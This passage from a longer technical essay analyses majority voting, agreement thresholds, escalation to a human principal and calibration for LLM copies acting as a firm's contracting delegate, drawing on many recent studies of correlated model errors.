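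The effective number describes the variance of the vote share and doesn't directly give the probability that a majority is wrong. In the example, the majority of five copies is wrong 6.6 per cent of the time. An effective number of 1.7 might lead one to expect an error rate between the 9.2 per cent of one independent copy and the 2.4 per cent of three, but the formula can't give the exact figure.

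It is possible to put a limit on what voting can gain, however, and Fortuna and Bertalanič do so for questions with two answers. On a case with p below one half, an unlimited number of copies lowers the error from p to 0. On one with p above one half, they raise it from p to 1. The change is therefore never larger than p or 1−p, whichever is smaller, and that is never more than 2p(1−p). Averaged over all cases, 2p(1−p) comes to

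2p̄(1−p̄)(1−ρ).

This is the most that voting can add to (or take from) the accuracy of one copy. In the example it is 8.4 percentage points, and the actual gain with unlimited copies is 4.2. At a ρ of 0.9 and the same average error, the limit would be 1.7 points. A firm that measures a correlation that high knows that voting won't help much, whatever its mix of cases.

### Why the correlation does not fix the floor

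The floor can be high even when ρ is low, or low when ρ is high. Anchan and Sen prove that, as copies are added, the error of a majority vote approaches the share of cases with p above one half, plus half the share with p exactly one half. This floor depends on the whole distribution of p across cases, whereas ρ depends only on the distribution's mean and variance. Two delegates can therefore have the same average error and the same ρ but very different floors.

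Anchan and Sen's usual illustration is a "common shock", in which all copies share a single outcome, right or wrong, with probability ρ and otherwise err independently. The floor is then ρ times the error rate of one copy, or 4.6 per cent for the average error and correlation in the example. Other distributions with the same mean and correlation give different floors. For instance, the copies might never err on about 823 of 1,000 cases, always err on 8, and err just under half the time on the other 169. The average error is again about 9.2 per cent and ρ about 0.50, but the floor is only 0.8 per cent. If the copies err just over half the time on those 169 cases, the mean and correlation hardly change, but the floor rises to 17.6 per cent.

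| Pattern of errors (average 9.2%, ρ about 0.50) | Five copies err | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 85 ordinary, 10 hard and 5 misleading cases | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| Common shock | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| Many cases just under one half | about 9% | 0.8% |
| Many cases just over one half | about 9% | 17.6% |

The last two rows are extreme cases, and the firm wouldn't notice the difference between them with five copies. When each copy is nearly as likely to be wrong as right on a question, so is a vote of five. The two rows show that the correlation alone is a poor guide to how larger votes perform.

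It does set an upper limit. Anchan and Sen show that for an average error ε below one half, the floor F satisfies

F ≤ ρε(1−ε) / (ρε(1−ε) + (1/2−ε)²).

The proof uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far above its mean when the variance is known. In the example, the bound is 0.0414 / (0.0414 + 0.408²), or 19.9 per cent. Anchan and Sen note that distributions can come arbitrarily close to the bound only if ρ is at most (1/2−ε)/(1−ε), which is 0.449 here. Since ρ is slightly higher, the bound holds but is a little loose. The highest possible floor is the 17.6 per cent in the table, and the lowest is 0.8 per cent.

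The bound is more useful when errors are fewer and less correlated. For an error rate of 5.5 per cent and a ρ of 0.12, Anchan and Sen calculate that the floor is at most 3.1 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent under a common shock. A firm that could tolerate 3.1 per cent would not need to know more about how the errors are distributed.

Otherwise the firm has to measure the floor itself. Two runs per case are enough to estimate ρ, because the share of cases on which both runs err estimates E[p²]. To estimate the floor, the firm needs many runs on each of many cases with known answers. With 200 old contracts, for example, it could run 15 copies on each and count the contracts that most copies get wrong. If the true floor is 5 per cent, it will find about ten such contracts, and its estimate of the floor will have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 5 per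 cent from 0.7 per cent. The old contracts also have to resemble the new ones, because a type of clause that never appears in the test could be the one that misleads the copies.

### Can eleven copies tolerate a correlation of 0.99?

Patel and colleagues are much more optimistic about correlated errors. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, they aim for the Six Sigma standard from manufacturing, which allows 3.4 errors per million. They say eleven agents that each err 5 per cent of the time could meet that standard with a correlation between their errors of up to about 0.99, which they call "robustness to moderate correlation".

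The paper's own bound contradicts this. It puts the error of the vote at no more than

(1−ρ) · P_ind + ρ · p,

where p is the error rate of one agent and P_ind the error of a vote among independent agents. At a ρ of 0.99 and a p of 0.05, the second term alone is 4.95 per cent, or 49,500 errors per million. That is almost exactly the error rate of a single agent.

The mistake is in the algebra. If we set the bound equal to the target and solve for ρ, the highest tolerable correlation is

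ρ_max = (3.4×10⁻⁶ − P_ind) / (p − P_ind).

Patel and colleagues instead print (p − 3.4×10⁻⁶) / (p − P_ind), which equals 1 minus the correct value, so a result near 1 means that the agents can tolerate almost no correlation. Eleven agents miss the target of 3.4 errors per million even if they are fully independent, because P_ind is 5.8 errors per million. The paper lists 13 agents as the minimum team size at this error rate. Thirteen independent agents make about one error per million, so they can tolerate a ρ of only about 0.00005.

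Patel and colleagues report far higher correlations: 0.42 before varying the temperature, 0.18 with a temperature of 0.7, and about 0.08 with models from different families. For 13 agents, their bound gives about 21,000, 9,000 and 4,000 errors per million. Yet they also report that their system reached 3.4 errors per million in three business applications.

These figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the formula is exact only for a common shock. Under other patterns of correlation, the error rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. In the example with 100 offers, five copies err 6.6 per cent of the time, while the formula gives at most 4.9. With an error rate of 5 per cent and a ρ of 0.08, the floor could be anywhere between zero and 1.8 per cent. The reported 3.4 per million is therefore possible, but nothing in the paper's theory of correlated errors supports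 expecting it. Patel and colleagues themselves write that consensus cannot correct errors that come from a bias all agents share. In their tests, it also failed when a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that no agent had, and both can be true of contract clauses.

### When copies estimate an amount

Some questions ask for an amount, such as a contract's yearly cost, and the firm may want to average the copies' estimates. On one case, let b be the bias, the difference between the model's average estimate and the truth. Each copy's error is then b plus a random part that averages zero and has variance σ². Averaging N copies leaves b unchanged and reduces the variance of the random part to σ²/N. When we square the total error and take its expected value, the cross term disappears because the random part averages zero:

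expected squared error = b² + σ²/N.

For example, suppose the copies all overlook a surcharge of €2,400, and their totals also scatter randomly with a standard deviation of €1,000. The typical (root-mean-square) error of one copy is √(2,400² + 1,000²) = €2,600. Averaging the totals of five copies reduces it to €2,441, and no number of copies can bring it below €2,400. Without the surcharge, averaging five copies would have reduced a typical error of €1,000 to €447. Taking the median instead wouldn't help, because every copy overlooks the same surcharge.

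Over many cases, the bias's share of a single copy's squared error is E[b²] / (E[b²] + E[σ²]), where E is the average over cases. Here it is 85 per cent, which leaves at most 15 per cent for averaging to remove. Biases on different cases don't cancel in this formula, because it squares each one before averaging. A delegate that is €2,400 too low on half of the contracts and €2,400 too high on the other half has an average bias of zero, but averaging its copies won't remove the €2,400 error on any contract.

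### A test with thirteen models

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested these predictions on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. They generated about 68 million answers for teams of up to 30 agents, some working alone and some allowed to revise their answers after seeing their teammates'. The agents answered school and competition mathematics problems, difficult multiple-choice general knowledge questions, and school science questions. The results for agents that worked alone apply directly to copies that vote.

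For each question, Fortuna and Bertalanič used up to 90 answers from the teams of 30 to estimate how often a model gave each answer. They then predicted team accuracy by drawing simulated teams at random from those answers and counting the votes. The real teams of other sizes came from separate runs, so their results were an independent test of the prediction. Over 650 combinations of model, task and team size, predicted and actual accuracy differed by 0.48 percentage points on average. This is strong evidence that copies working alone err independently on a given question, and that differences between questions account for nearly all the correlation.

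That correlation was high, with ρ ranging from 0.53 to 0.97 across models and tasks and a mean of 0.78. If we average each model's ρ over the five tasks, five agents were equivalent to 1.06 to 1.40 independent ones, and thirty to only 1.07 to 1.53. Going from two agents to thirty raised the vote's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the task. The limit on the gain from voting, 2p̄(1−p̄)(1−ρ), held for all 65 pairs of model and task. The predicted gain with unlimited copies averaged only 11 to 21 per cent of that limit.

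Some copies often found the right answer but were outvoted. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, a single agent was right 34.3 per cent of the time. In a team of 30, at least one agent was right on 54.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote still scored only 34.3 per cent, so the right answer was outvoted on a fifth of the questions. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call it "confabulation consensus" when agents with correlated errors agree on a wrong answer. They point out that voting necessarily scores zero on questions where a minority is right and the majority wrong. Recovering those answers requires examining the reasoning behind them.

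Raising the temperature made the copies more varied but did not improve the vote. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on 400 school mathematics problems that had unusually large numbers.

| Temperature | Different answers among 30 copies | ρ | At least one copy right | One copy right | Vote of 30 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.92 | 13.5% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.85 | 18.2% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
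| 0.7 | 10.0 | 0.79 | 19.8% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| 1.0 | 13.0 | 0.75 | 22.8% | 10.2% | 11.0% |

The correlation fell steadily, but the extra variety was mostly among wrong answers, and the most common answer to most questions stayed the same. A firm that raises the temperature to make its copies disagree more may therefore lower ρ without improving its decisions. The fall from 0.42 to 0.18 that Patel and colleagues report may likewise not indicate better decisions.

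To test estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič used Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a figure nobody is expected to know, such as how far the people of Australia would reach if they joined hands in a line. The answers span many powers of ten, so the researchers measured errors in powers of ten and combined estimates with the geometric mean. Ten models answered 529 problems. Bias on individual questions made up 87 per cent of the squared error, so even an unlimited number of copies could have removed only about 13 per cent. The formula b² + σ²/N predicted the squared error at each team size N to within 0.6 per cent on average.

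Five copies reduced the average error from 1.84 to 1.73 powers of ten. Thirty reduced it to 1.71, so a typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about 51 instead of 69. The direction of the models' biases varied from question to question. Qwen3-8B's estimates were neither too high nor too low on average across questions, but averaging five of them reduced its error by only 2 per cent.

The Australian line shows how a bias arises. The right answer is about 45.7 million metres. In one run, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B all used a sensible method, multiplying the population by the span of a person's arms, but four reported a figure about ten times smaller than the product in their own working. The geometric mean was therefore about 4.5 million metres, and more copies would have confirmed that wrong figure.

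### How far the results carry over to a delegate

The answer format probably contributed to this mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič told the models to give the final answer first and a short explanation afterwards, so most of them stated a figure before working it out. They chose this format to measure the models' immediate answers, and they warn that the size of the voting limit is specific to this format. A delegate that reads a contract would normally reason before answering.

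Two of the 13 models reasoned before answering regardless of instructions, and voting helped them more. Their average ρ was 0.66, against 0.81 for the others. Going from one agent to thirty raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the other eleven models' accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +1.0 points. One of the two often hit its token limit on the harder tasks, so its results there are lower bounds. Reasoning seems to help the vote because mistakes in a chain of steps vary more than mistaken first guesses. Two models are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

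Yang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They compared single answers with self-consistency on four sets of questions, using models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that reasoned step by step. Self-consistency raised the average score from 48.6 to 53.2 per cent. On GSM8K the score rose from 74.2 to 80.8 per cent, but on a set of competition problems it rose only from 11.7 to 12.5. This is what the varying-case model predicts when the most likely answer to most questions is wrong.

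All these models are small by the standards of 2026, and a firm would probably use a much stronger one. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but we can infer little about ρ or the floor from that. If training removes careless slips faster than misunderstandings, the remaining errors will be the ones copies share. In the example with 100 offers, suppose a better model never errs on the ordinary cases and errs only 10 per cent of the time on the hard ones, but still errs 90 per cent of the time on the misleading ones. One copy's error rate falls from 9.2 to 5.5 per cent, and ρ rises from 0.50 to 0.74. Five copies err 5.0 per cent of the time, so voting now lowers the error rate by only half a percentage point.

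The estimation results need even more caution, because they rest on one set of problems and some of its official answers are implausible. For 144 of the 529 problems, the models' median estimate differed from the official answer by more than a factor of 1,000. Without those problems, the bias still made up 82 per cent of the squared error, so bad answers don't explain the result. But adding up the charges in a contract is very different from guessing the length of a human chain. A good model may have no bias on most contracts, where every figure is on the page, and a large bias on the few where a charge is in an appendix or the tax treatment is unclear.

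A delegate's cases also differ from test questions because they come from a counterparty. Suppliers reuse their standard contracts, so a clause that misleads the model once may recur in every offer from that supplier. If 5 per cent of a firm's contracts mislead the model and all of them come from one supplier, a vote will look reliable until the firm negotiates with that supplier, and then fail nearly every time. A supplier that noticed which wording the delegate misreads could also use it on purpose. The floor that a firm measures on its old contracts is therefore an average over the suppliers and wording in that sample, and the firm should measure it again when either changes.

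## When agreement justifies signing and disagreement justifies asking

A majority vote produces a decision even when the copies split three to two. The firm can instead let the delegate act only when enough copies agree, and otherwise have it escalate, passing the decision back to the principal. The agreement rate, the share of copies that give the most common answer, then determines whether the delegate or the principal decides.

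### Coverage and the errors that remain

Coverage is the share of cases on which the delegate acts. Let g_i be 1 if it acts on case i and 0 if it escalates, and let e_i be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. Over n cases,

coverage = Σ g_i / n, and error rate among the cases acted on = Σ g_i e_i / Σ g_i.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who worked out in 1970 how to balance errors against the drawbacks of declining to answer. The firm needs to know both how often the delegate is wrong when it acts and how often it acts at all. A delegate that acted only on one-page contracts might never make a mistake, but somebody would still have to read all the others. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods by their error rates at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions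 they answer.

The 100 offers consist of 85 ordinary, 10 hard and 5 misleading cases, on which each copy errs 2, 30 and 90 per cent of the time respectively. On a case with error rate p, three copies all agree with probability (1−p)³ + p³, and they agree on the wrong answer with probability p³. The table gives the totals over all the offers for this rule and others.

| Rule for acting | Offers acted on | Wrong decisions | Error rate among offers acted on | Share of errors from misleading cases |
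|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 100 | 9.2 | 9.2% | 49% |
| Majority of three | 100 | 7.1 | 7.1% | 68% |
| Three of three | 87.4 | 3.9 | 4.5% | 93% |
| At least four of five | 94.9 | 4.9 | 5.2% | 94% |
| Five of five | 81.5 | 3.0 | 3.7% | 99% |

Requiring all three copies to agree halves the error rate of a single copy, and the delegate still handles 87 per cent of the offers. Nearly all the remaining errors come from the misleading cases, in which all three copies misread the contract 73 per cent of the time. If the copies' errors were independent, a unanimous answer would be wrong only about once in a thousand times.

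The rule escalates 12.6 offers, and a majority vote would have decided 3.2 of them wrongly. A person who reads all 12.6 correctly prevents 45 per cent of the vote's errors, but confirms the majority's answer three times out of four. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on two similar quantities, the share of their questions that were relevant and the share of obstacles their questions resolved. It combines the two with a harmonic mean, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

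### Agents that repeat their own mistakes

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested this kind of rule on agents that use tools. Four models each attempted 200 questions from HotpotQA ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs. Each question requires combining facts from two of ten paragraphs, and the agents could search for titles, retrieve a text or give a final answer. Mehta then drew groups of three runs from the ten and compared a majority vote with a rule of answering only if all three agree.

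| Model | One run right | Majority of three right | Right when three of three agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Requiring unanimity raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but left about 40 per cent of questions for someone else to answer. It hardly improved Gemini's accuracy. Requiring five out of five answers to agree raised GPT-5's accuracy further, to 90.2 per cent at 48 per cent coverage, but Gemini's only to 74.3 per cent.

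Agreement on the steps was more informative for Gemini than agreement on the answer. When its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 86.5 per cent of the time, and when they followed four or more, 41.2 per cent. Part of that gap reflects how difficult the questions were, but the relationship remained after Mehta controlled for difficulty. A firm that records what each copy searched for and opened could use this as a second signal.

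On 5.5 to 10 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, the runs followed at most two action sequences and most gave a wrong answer. Mehta explains that an early wrong step commits an agent to everything that follows from it. Suppose the cleaning contract puts the firm's exit right in an annex, under the heading "break option". If every copy first searches for "termination", they will all find only a clause about breach of contract, reason correctly from it and agree that there is no exit right.

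The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Claude's and GPT-5's runs had diverged by the second step on 4 to 6 per cent of questions, compared with about half for Llama, and consistent errors made up 61 per cent of Claude's errors but 25 per cent of Llama's. However, agreement at the second step predicted a correct final answer little better than chance. Mehta also contrasts the small gains from voting with the 5 to 17 points that Wang and colleagues reported for questions answered without tools. But Wang and colleagues used much older models, and Oh and Lee's results show that voting can add little for newer models even without tools.

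Some of the consistent errors were correct answers that had been marked wrong. Mehta's program accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it, so it rejected "Pasek and Paul" when the reference was "Pasek & Paul". On the 36 hardest questions, it marked 52 consistent answers wrong. An annotator judged about 30 per cent of these to be correct answers in different words and the rest to be real mistakes. Only one person checked them, but the true share of consistent errors is probably somewhat below the reported 5.5 to 10 per cent.

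Running a model again was a better way to detect wrong answers than asking how confident it was. The AUROC is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. For three of the models, consistency across five runs had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, while the models' own confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55.

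### High agreement on hard science questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found much weaker evidence for trusting agreement. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course each drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000. Half the data came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and half from the AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

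On GPQA, gpt-4.1 reached an agreement rate of at least 80 per cent in 77 per cent of results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that rate in 62 per cent of results on the same questions, and its majority answer was wrong in 36 per cent of those. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 52 per cent against 48 per cent for gpt-4.1. Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller check on Claude models, with 48 questions and ten samples each. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but 36 per cent of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

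Ding calls gpt-4.1 the "frontier" model, but the version used in a later check dates from April 2025, and the course results do not include the version used. The participants also wrote their own prompts. The later check used 48 questions, a known version and a fixed prompt, and gpt-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the smaller model did but was no more accurate. Option order explains some of the agreement. When Ding shuffled the options, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 per cent, although the sample was small. A few of the official answers may also be wrong.

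In most of these tests, the models answered without reasoning first. When gpt-4.1-mini reasoned step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39 to 28 per cent. A delegate reading a contract would normally reason, so 48 per cent is probably too pessimistic for it.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's gpt-4.1 data to find out why the wrong answers agreed. They used some participants' samples to estimate the model's preferences among each question's wrong options, then simulated independent votes with those preferences. On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 per cent of the agreement in other participants' wrong votes. In their own tests with five open-weight models, it reproduced essentially all of it. This is the same mechanism as in the misleading offers.

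Small models can do even worse. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per GPQA question from two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the questions where a model's samples agreed most, one model was right 52.5 per cent of the time and the other 28.6 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Agreement was still a good reason to stop sampling. In Ding's data, stopping once a consensus had formed cut the number of samples by 60 per cent without increasing the error rate. But passing low-agreement questions to a larger model gave at most 36 per cent accuracy, while using gpt-4.1-mini for everything gave 40 per cent. The larger model was more consistent, but it wasn't better at the questions passed to it.

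### Does agreement mean less as models become more consistent?

A newer model's unanimous answers can be more reliable than an older model's, even though disagreement among its copies reveals a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an older model errs on 20 cases in 100, and its copies agree unanimously on 8 wrong answers and 62 right ones. A newer model errs on 5 cases in 100, and its copies agree on 4 wrong answers and 91 right ones. A unanimous answer from the older model is wrong 11 per cent of the time, and one from the newer model 4 per cent. But escalating every disagreement catches 12 of the older model's 20 errors and only one of the newer model's 5.

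Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found both changes within a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3, which can answer with or without reasoning first, using the same weights. Althoubi drew eight answers per problem from two sizes of the model on five sets of questions. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match, typically by 13 percentage points. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right also fell, on average, from 37 to 14 per cent. Agreement was a slightly worse guide to which answers were right when the model reasoned, though not on every set of questions.

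Larger models show a similar tendency. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the questions on which all 15 samples gave the same wrong answer. In these older model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) took three further samples for each trivia answer. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. Disagreement would have exposed the other eleven, but seventeen errors are too few to estimate a rate.

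The most favourable evidence comes from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, which examines logic and close reading. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, had GPT-5 answer 1,037 questions five times each. All five answers matched on 92.8 per cent of the questions. The majority answer was wrong on only about ten questions, so at most about 1 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong. Voting raised accuracy from 97.3 to 99.0 per cent, removing 18 of about 28 errors. Ku calls this gain negligible, but a firm that signs many contracts might value it. The model may have seen these questions in training, although it did about as well on 77 newer ones.

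The models and prompts differed from Ding's, but much of the gap between the two results probably comes from how often a model misunderstands each kind of question. Reading a contract is more like the LSAT than graduate chemistry. But unlike an LSAT question, a supplier's contract may not have one agreed interpretation or contain all the text needed to reach it.

### Measuring agreement between written answers

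Free text needs a measure of agreement that ignores wording. The earlier method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the operator samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the probability of group c. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. In a simple version, p_c is the share of copies in the group. If four copies write in different words that the firm may leave after 90 days, and one writes that it must stay a full year, then H = −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50. If all five mean the same, H is 0, and if they give five different readings it is 1.61.

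The delegate would act when H, the semantic entropy of the copies' answers, is low. Differences in wording alone don't raise H, but H is also zero when every copy gives the same wrong reading. In Tan and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for consistent errors was 0.46, no better than guessing.

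### Setting the threshold from three costs

The cleaning firm can now sign an offer, refuse it or ask a person. Let q be the probability, given the votes, that the offer meets the mandate. Let B be the cost of signing a bad offer, M the cost of missing a good one and A the cost of the principal's attention. Signing has an expected cost of (1−q)B, refusing costs qM, and asking costs A if the principal always decides correctly. The firm should therefore

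- sign if q is above 1 − A/B,
- refuse if q is below A/M,
- and ask in between.

If A exceeds BM/(B+M), there is no gap between the two limits, so asking is never the best choice. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the same rule for an agent with one kind of error. The agent should act when its probability of being right exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the loss from asking to the loss from an error.

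With the earlier figures, B is €48,000 and M is €2,000. Suppose a manager's time to read the contract costs €100. The firm should sign above 99.8 per cent, refuse below 5 per cent and ask the manager in between. It would stop asking only if the manager's time cost more than €1,920. The next table gives the reliability of each vote in the example with 100 offers.

| Vote of five copies | Offers per 100 | Majority right | Majority right if errors were independent |
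|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 81.5 | 96.3% | 99.999% |
| 4–1 | 13.4 | 85.6% | 99.9% |
| 3–2 | 5.1 | 67.1% | 90.8% |

If approvals and refusals are equally reliable, signing after a unanimous approval has an expected cost of about €1,750, against €100 for asking, so the manager should read every contract that the copies approve. A firm that wrongly assumed the copies were independent would sign even after a 4–1 vote. After a unanimous refusal, the offer has only a 3.7 per cent chance of being good, and refusing it has an expected cost of €73, which is less than the cost of asking. For this contract, the copies therefore save the manager's time only by discarding bad offers.

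For smaller purchases, the copies can also sign. A unanimous approval is enough when a bad deal would cost less than about €2,700. On a €300 order of cleaning supplies, even a 3–2 approval has an expected cost of only €99, so asking isn't worth the cost.

The principal can make mistakes too. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior AI agent that can escalate to a senior one. It sets the limit by subtracting the cost ratio from the senior's reliability instead of from 1. If the manager misreads one contract in twenty, the limit for signing falls from 99.8 to 94.8 per cent, and a unanimous approval is enough to sign. Asking such a manager would add mistakes as well as cost, unless the manager takes more care over contracts that the delegate sends.

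Asking a person is also harder to justify when many questions compete for their attention. In an example in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent lacks a piece of information that it can search for or request from a human. It asks at once if the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if the penalty is 8, and after six if it is 60. The firm's copies could likewise look for the supplier's general terms before asking the manager. When they do ask, they should include the competing readings, since the contract may be ambiguous.

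The operator should set these limits in the coordinator and not leave the choice to the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was and asked whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when accuracy was about 53 per cent, while four other models still escalated half the time when it was above 90 per cent. When the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for asking, which made 75 per cent the right limit, GPT-5-mini chose correctly 65 per cent of the time. Stating the penalties and allowing more reasoning raised this to 87 per cent.

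### Calibrating on past cases of the same kind

Copies that all agree can still be wrong, and a few copies don't even give a good estimate of the agreement rate. Mehta uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that, with probability 1−δ, the rate among k runs lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)) of the true probability of the most likely answer. At 95 per cent confidence, that margin is 0.78 for three runs, which rules out almost nothing, and still 0.30 for twenty.

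The firm therefore has to measure how often each vote is right. It can reuse the old contracts from its estimate of the floor, sort them by how five copies voted, and count the errors in each group. It should keep approvals and refusals separate, since the copies may be better at one than the other. It should also choose the threshold on some of the contracts and test it on the rest, because the threshold that does best on one set will usually do a little worse on another.

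Mehta counts it as an advantage that agreement needs no calibration set. Agreement can rank cases from more to less doubtful without one, but the ranking doesn't give the firm an error rate. Gemini's runs were unanimous more often than those of the other three models, and their unanimous answers were wrong more than twice as often. A firm that ran Gemini without checking any answers would have seen only the high agreement.

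Calibration on one kind of case may not hold for another. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), unanimous answers from a panel of four different models were right 99.5 per cent of the time on a set of mathematics problems and 76.9 per cent on GPQA. Calibration on one model may not hold for another either. Althoubi fitted a confidence score to Google's Gemma models and applied it to the Olmo models. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 34 percentage points, compared with 10 for a score fitted to Olmo itself. The firm should recalibrate when it changes the model, and should not use results from cleaning contracts to set a threshold for leases.

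Most firms have too few past cases to set a threshold for high-stakes decisions. With 200 old contracts, about 163 would produce a unanimous vote and about six of those votes would be wrong. The firm could then estimate the error rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is enough to set a threshold for small purchases. But the firm would need about 1,440 unanimous approvals with no errors to show with 95 per cent confidence that such approvals are right 99.8 per cent of the time, the accuracy needed for the cleaning contract.

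Ordinary use won't provide the missing evidence, because the manager sees only the cases where the copies disagree. If every copy misreads a misleading clause the same way, the manager won't see it until it causes a loss. The coordinator should therefore also send the manager a random sample of unanimous cases. In the example, checking one in five unanimous cases would uncover a shared error about once every 170 offers.

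## Different copies, conferring copies, or one copy that thinks longer

In the example with 100 offers, the delegate misreads five contracts nine times out of ten, and adding identical copies doesn't correct those misreadings. The firm could instead use the money for the extra copies to vary the copies' instructions or evidence, run different models side by side, let the copies confer before they vote, or give one copy the whole budget to think for longer.

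### Varying the wording, the role or the evidence

The easiest change is to give each copy the question in a different form. One copy might read the contract in its original order, another might read the definitions first, and a third might have to list the firm's obligations before it answers.

This helps when the misreading depends on something the firm has varied, such as the order of the clauses. Order can matter a lot, as Ding's small test with shuffled answer options showed. Suppose that, on one misleading contract, a copy errs 90 per cent of the time if it reads the clauses in their original order, but 20 per cent of the time if it reads the definitions first. A vote of five copies that all use the original order is wrong 99 per cent of the time. If three of the five read the definitions first, the vote is wrong 41 per cent of the time, and if all five do, 6 per cent. A firm that knows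 which order works better should therefore use it for every copy, and mixing the two is a hedge for a firm that doesn't know. The new order may also cause mistakes on contracts the delegate used to read correctly.

Operators often assign the copies different roles instead. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) measured how much roles change what copies write. Three copies of Qwen2.5-14B worked on 100 school mathematics problems, one as a methodical solver, one as a sceptical verifier and one as a concise expert. A separate model, called an encoder, converted each copy's reasoning into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The mean cosine similarity between the copies' vectors was 0.888, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. On harder competition problems it was 0.904.

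The paper also reports an effective rank of 2.17 out of 3, and concludes that such a committee has the diversity of roughly two independent chains of reasoning. Effective rank is exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j), where p_j is the share of the vectors' spread in direction j, as measured by singular values. But any three vectors of equal length with pairwise similarities of 0.888 have an effective rank of about 2.2, so the effective rank adds almost no information beyond the similarity. If 0.888 were an error correlation, the formula for the effective number of copies would give 1.08 instead of two.

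Neither number measures errors. Copies working on the same problem use the same vocabulary and quantities, so their texts will be similar even if one is right and the other wrong. "The firm may leave after 90 days" and "the firm may not leave after 90 days" would probably get very similar vectors. Two copies can also make the same mistake, such as overlooking a surcharge, but word their reasoning quite differently. The researchers call such vectors a coarse proxy that partly reflects topic rather than reasoning. When they adjusted the vectors to be at right angles, which reduces the similarity to 0, and weighted the votes accordingly, accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with 87 per cent without the adjustment. Scores varied by up to three points when they repeated the experiment, so the difference may be due to chance.

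In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave five copies of Qwen2.5-7B the roles of assistant, mathematician, lawyer, economist and programmer. On GSM8K maths problems, a vote of the five scored 93.7 per cent, against 94.0 for five copies without roles. The average copy did worse with a role (80.5 per cent) than without one (87.1). On professional medicine questions, roles such as doctor and psychologist raised the vote's score from 79.4 to 82.4 per cent, although the average copy hardly improved. The medical roles may have made the copies err on different questions, but this is one result on one set of questions.

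Giving the copies different evidence is more promising than giving them different roles because it provides new information. One copy could also read the supplier's general terms, and another could read last year's contract. Every copy should still receive the complete current contract, because if only one in five receives the annex with the break option, the other four will outvote it.

### The precedent of N-version programming

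Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, as *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes it, separate teams write their own versions of a program from the same requirements. All the versions run on each input, and a majority vote or similar rule decides the output. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

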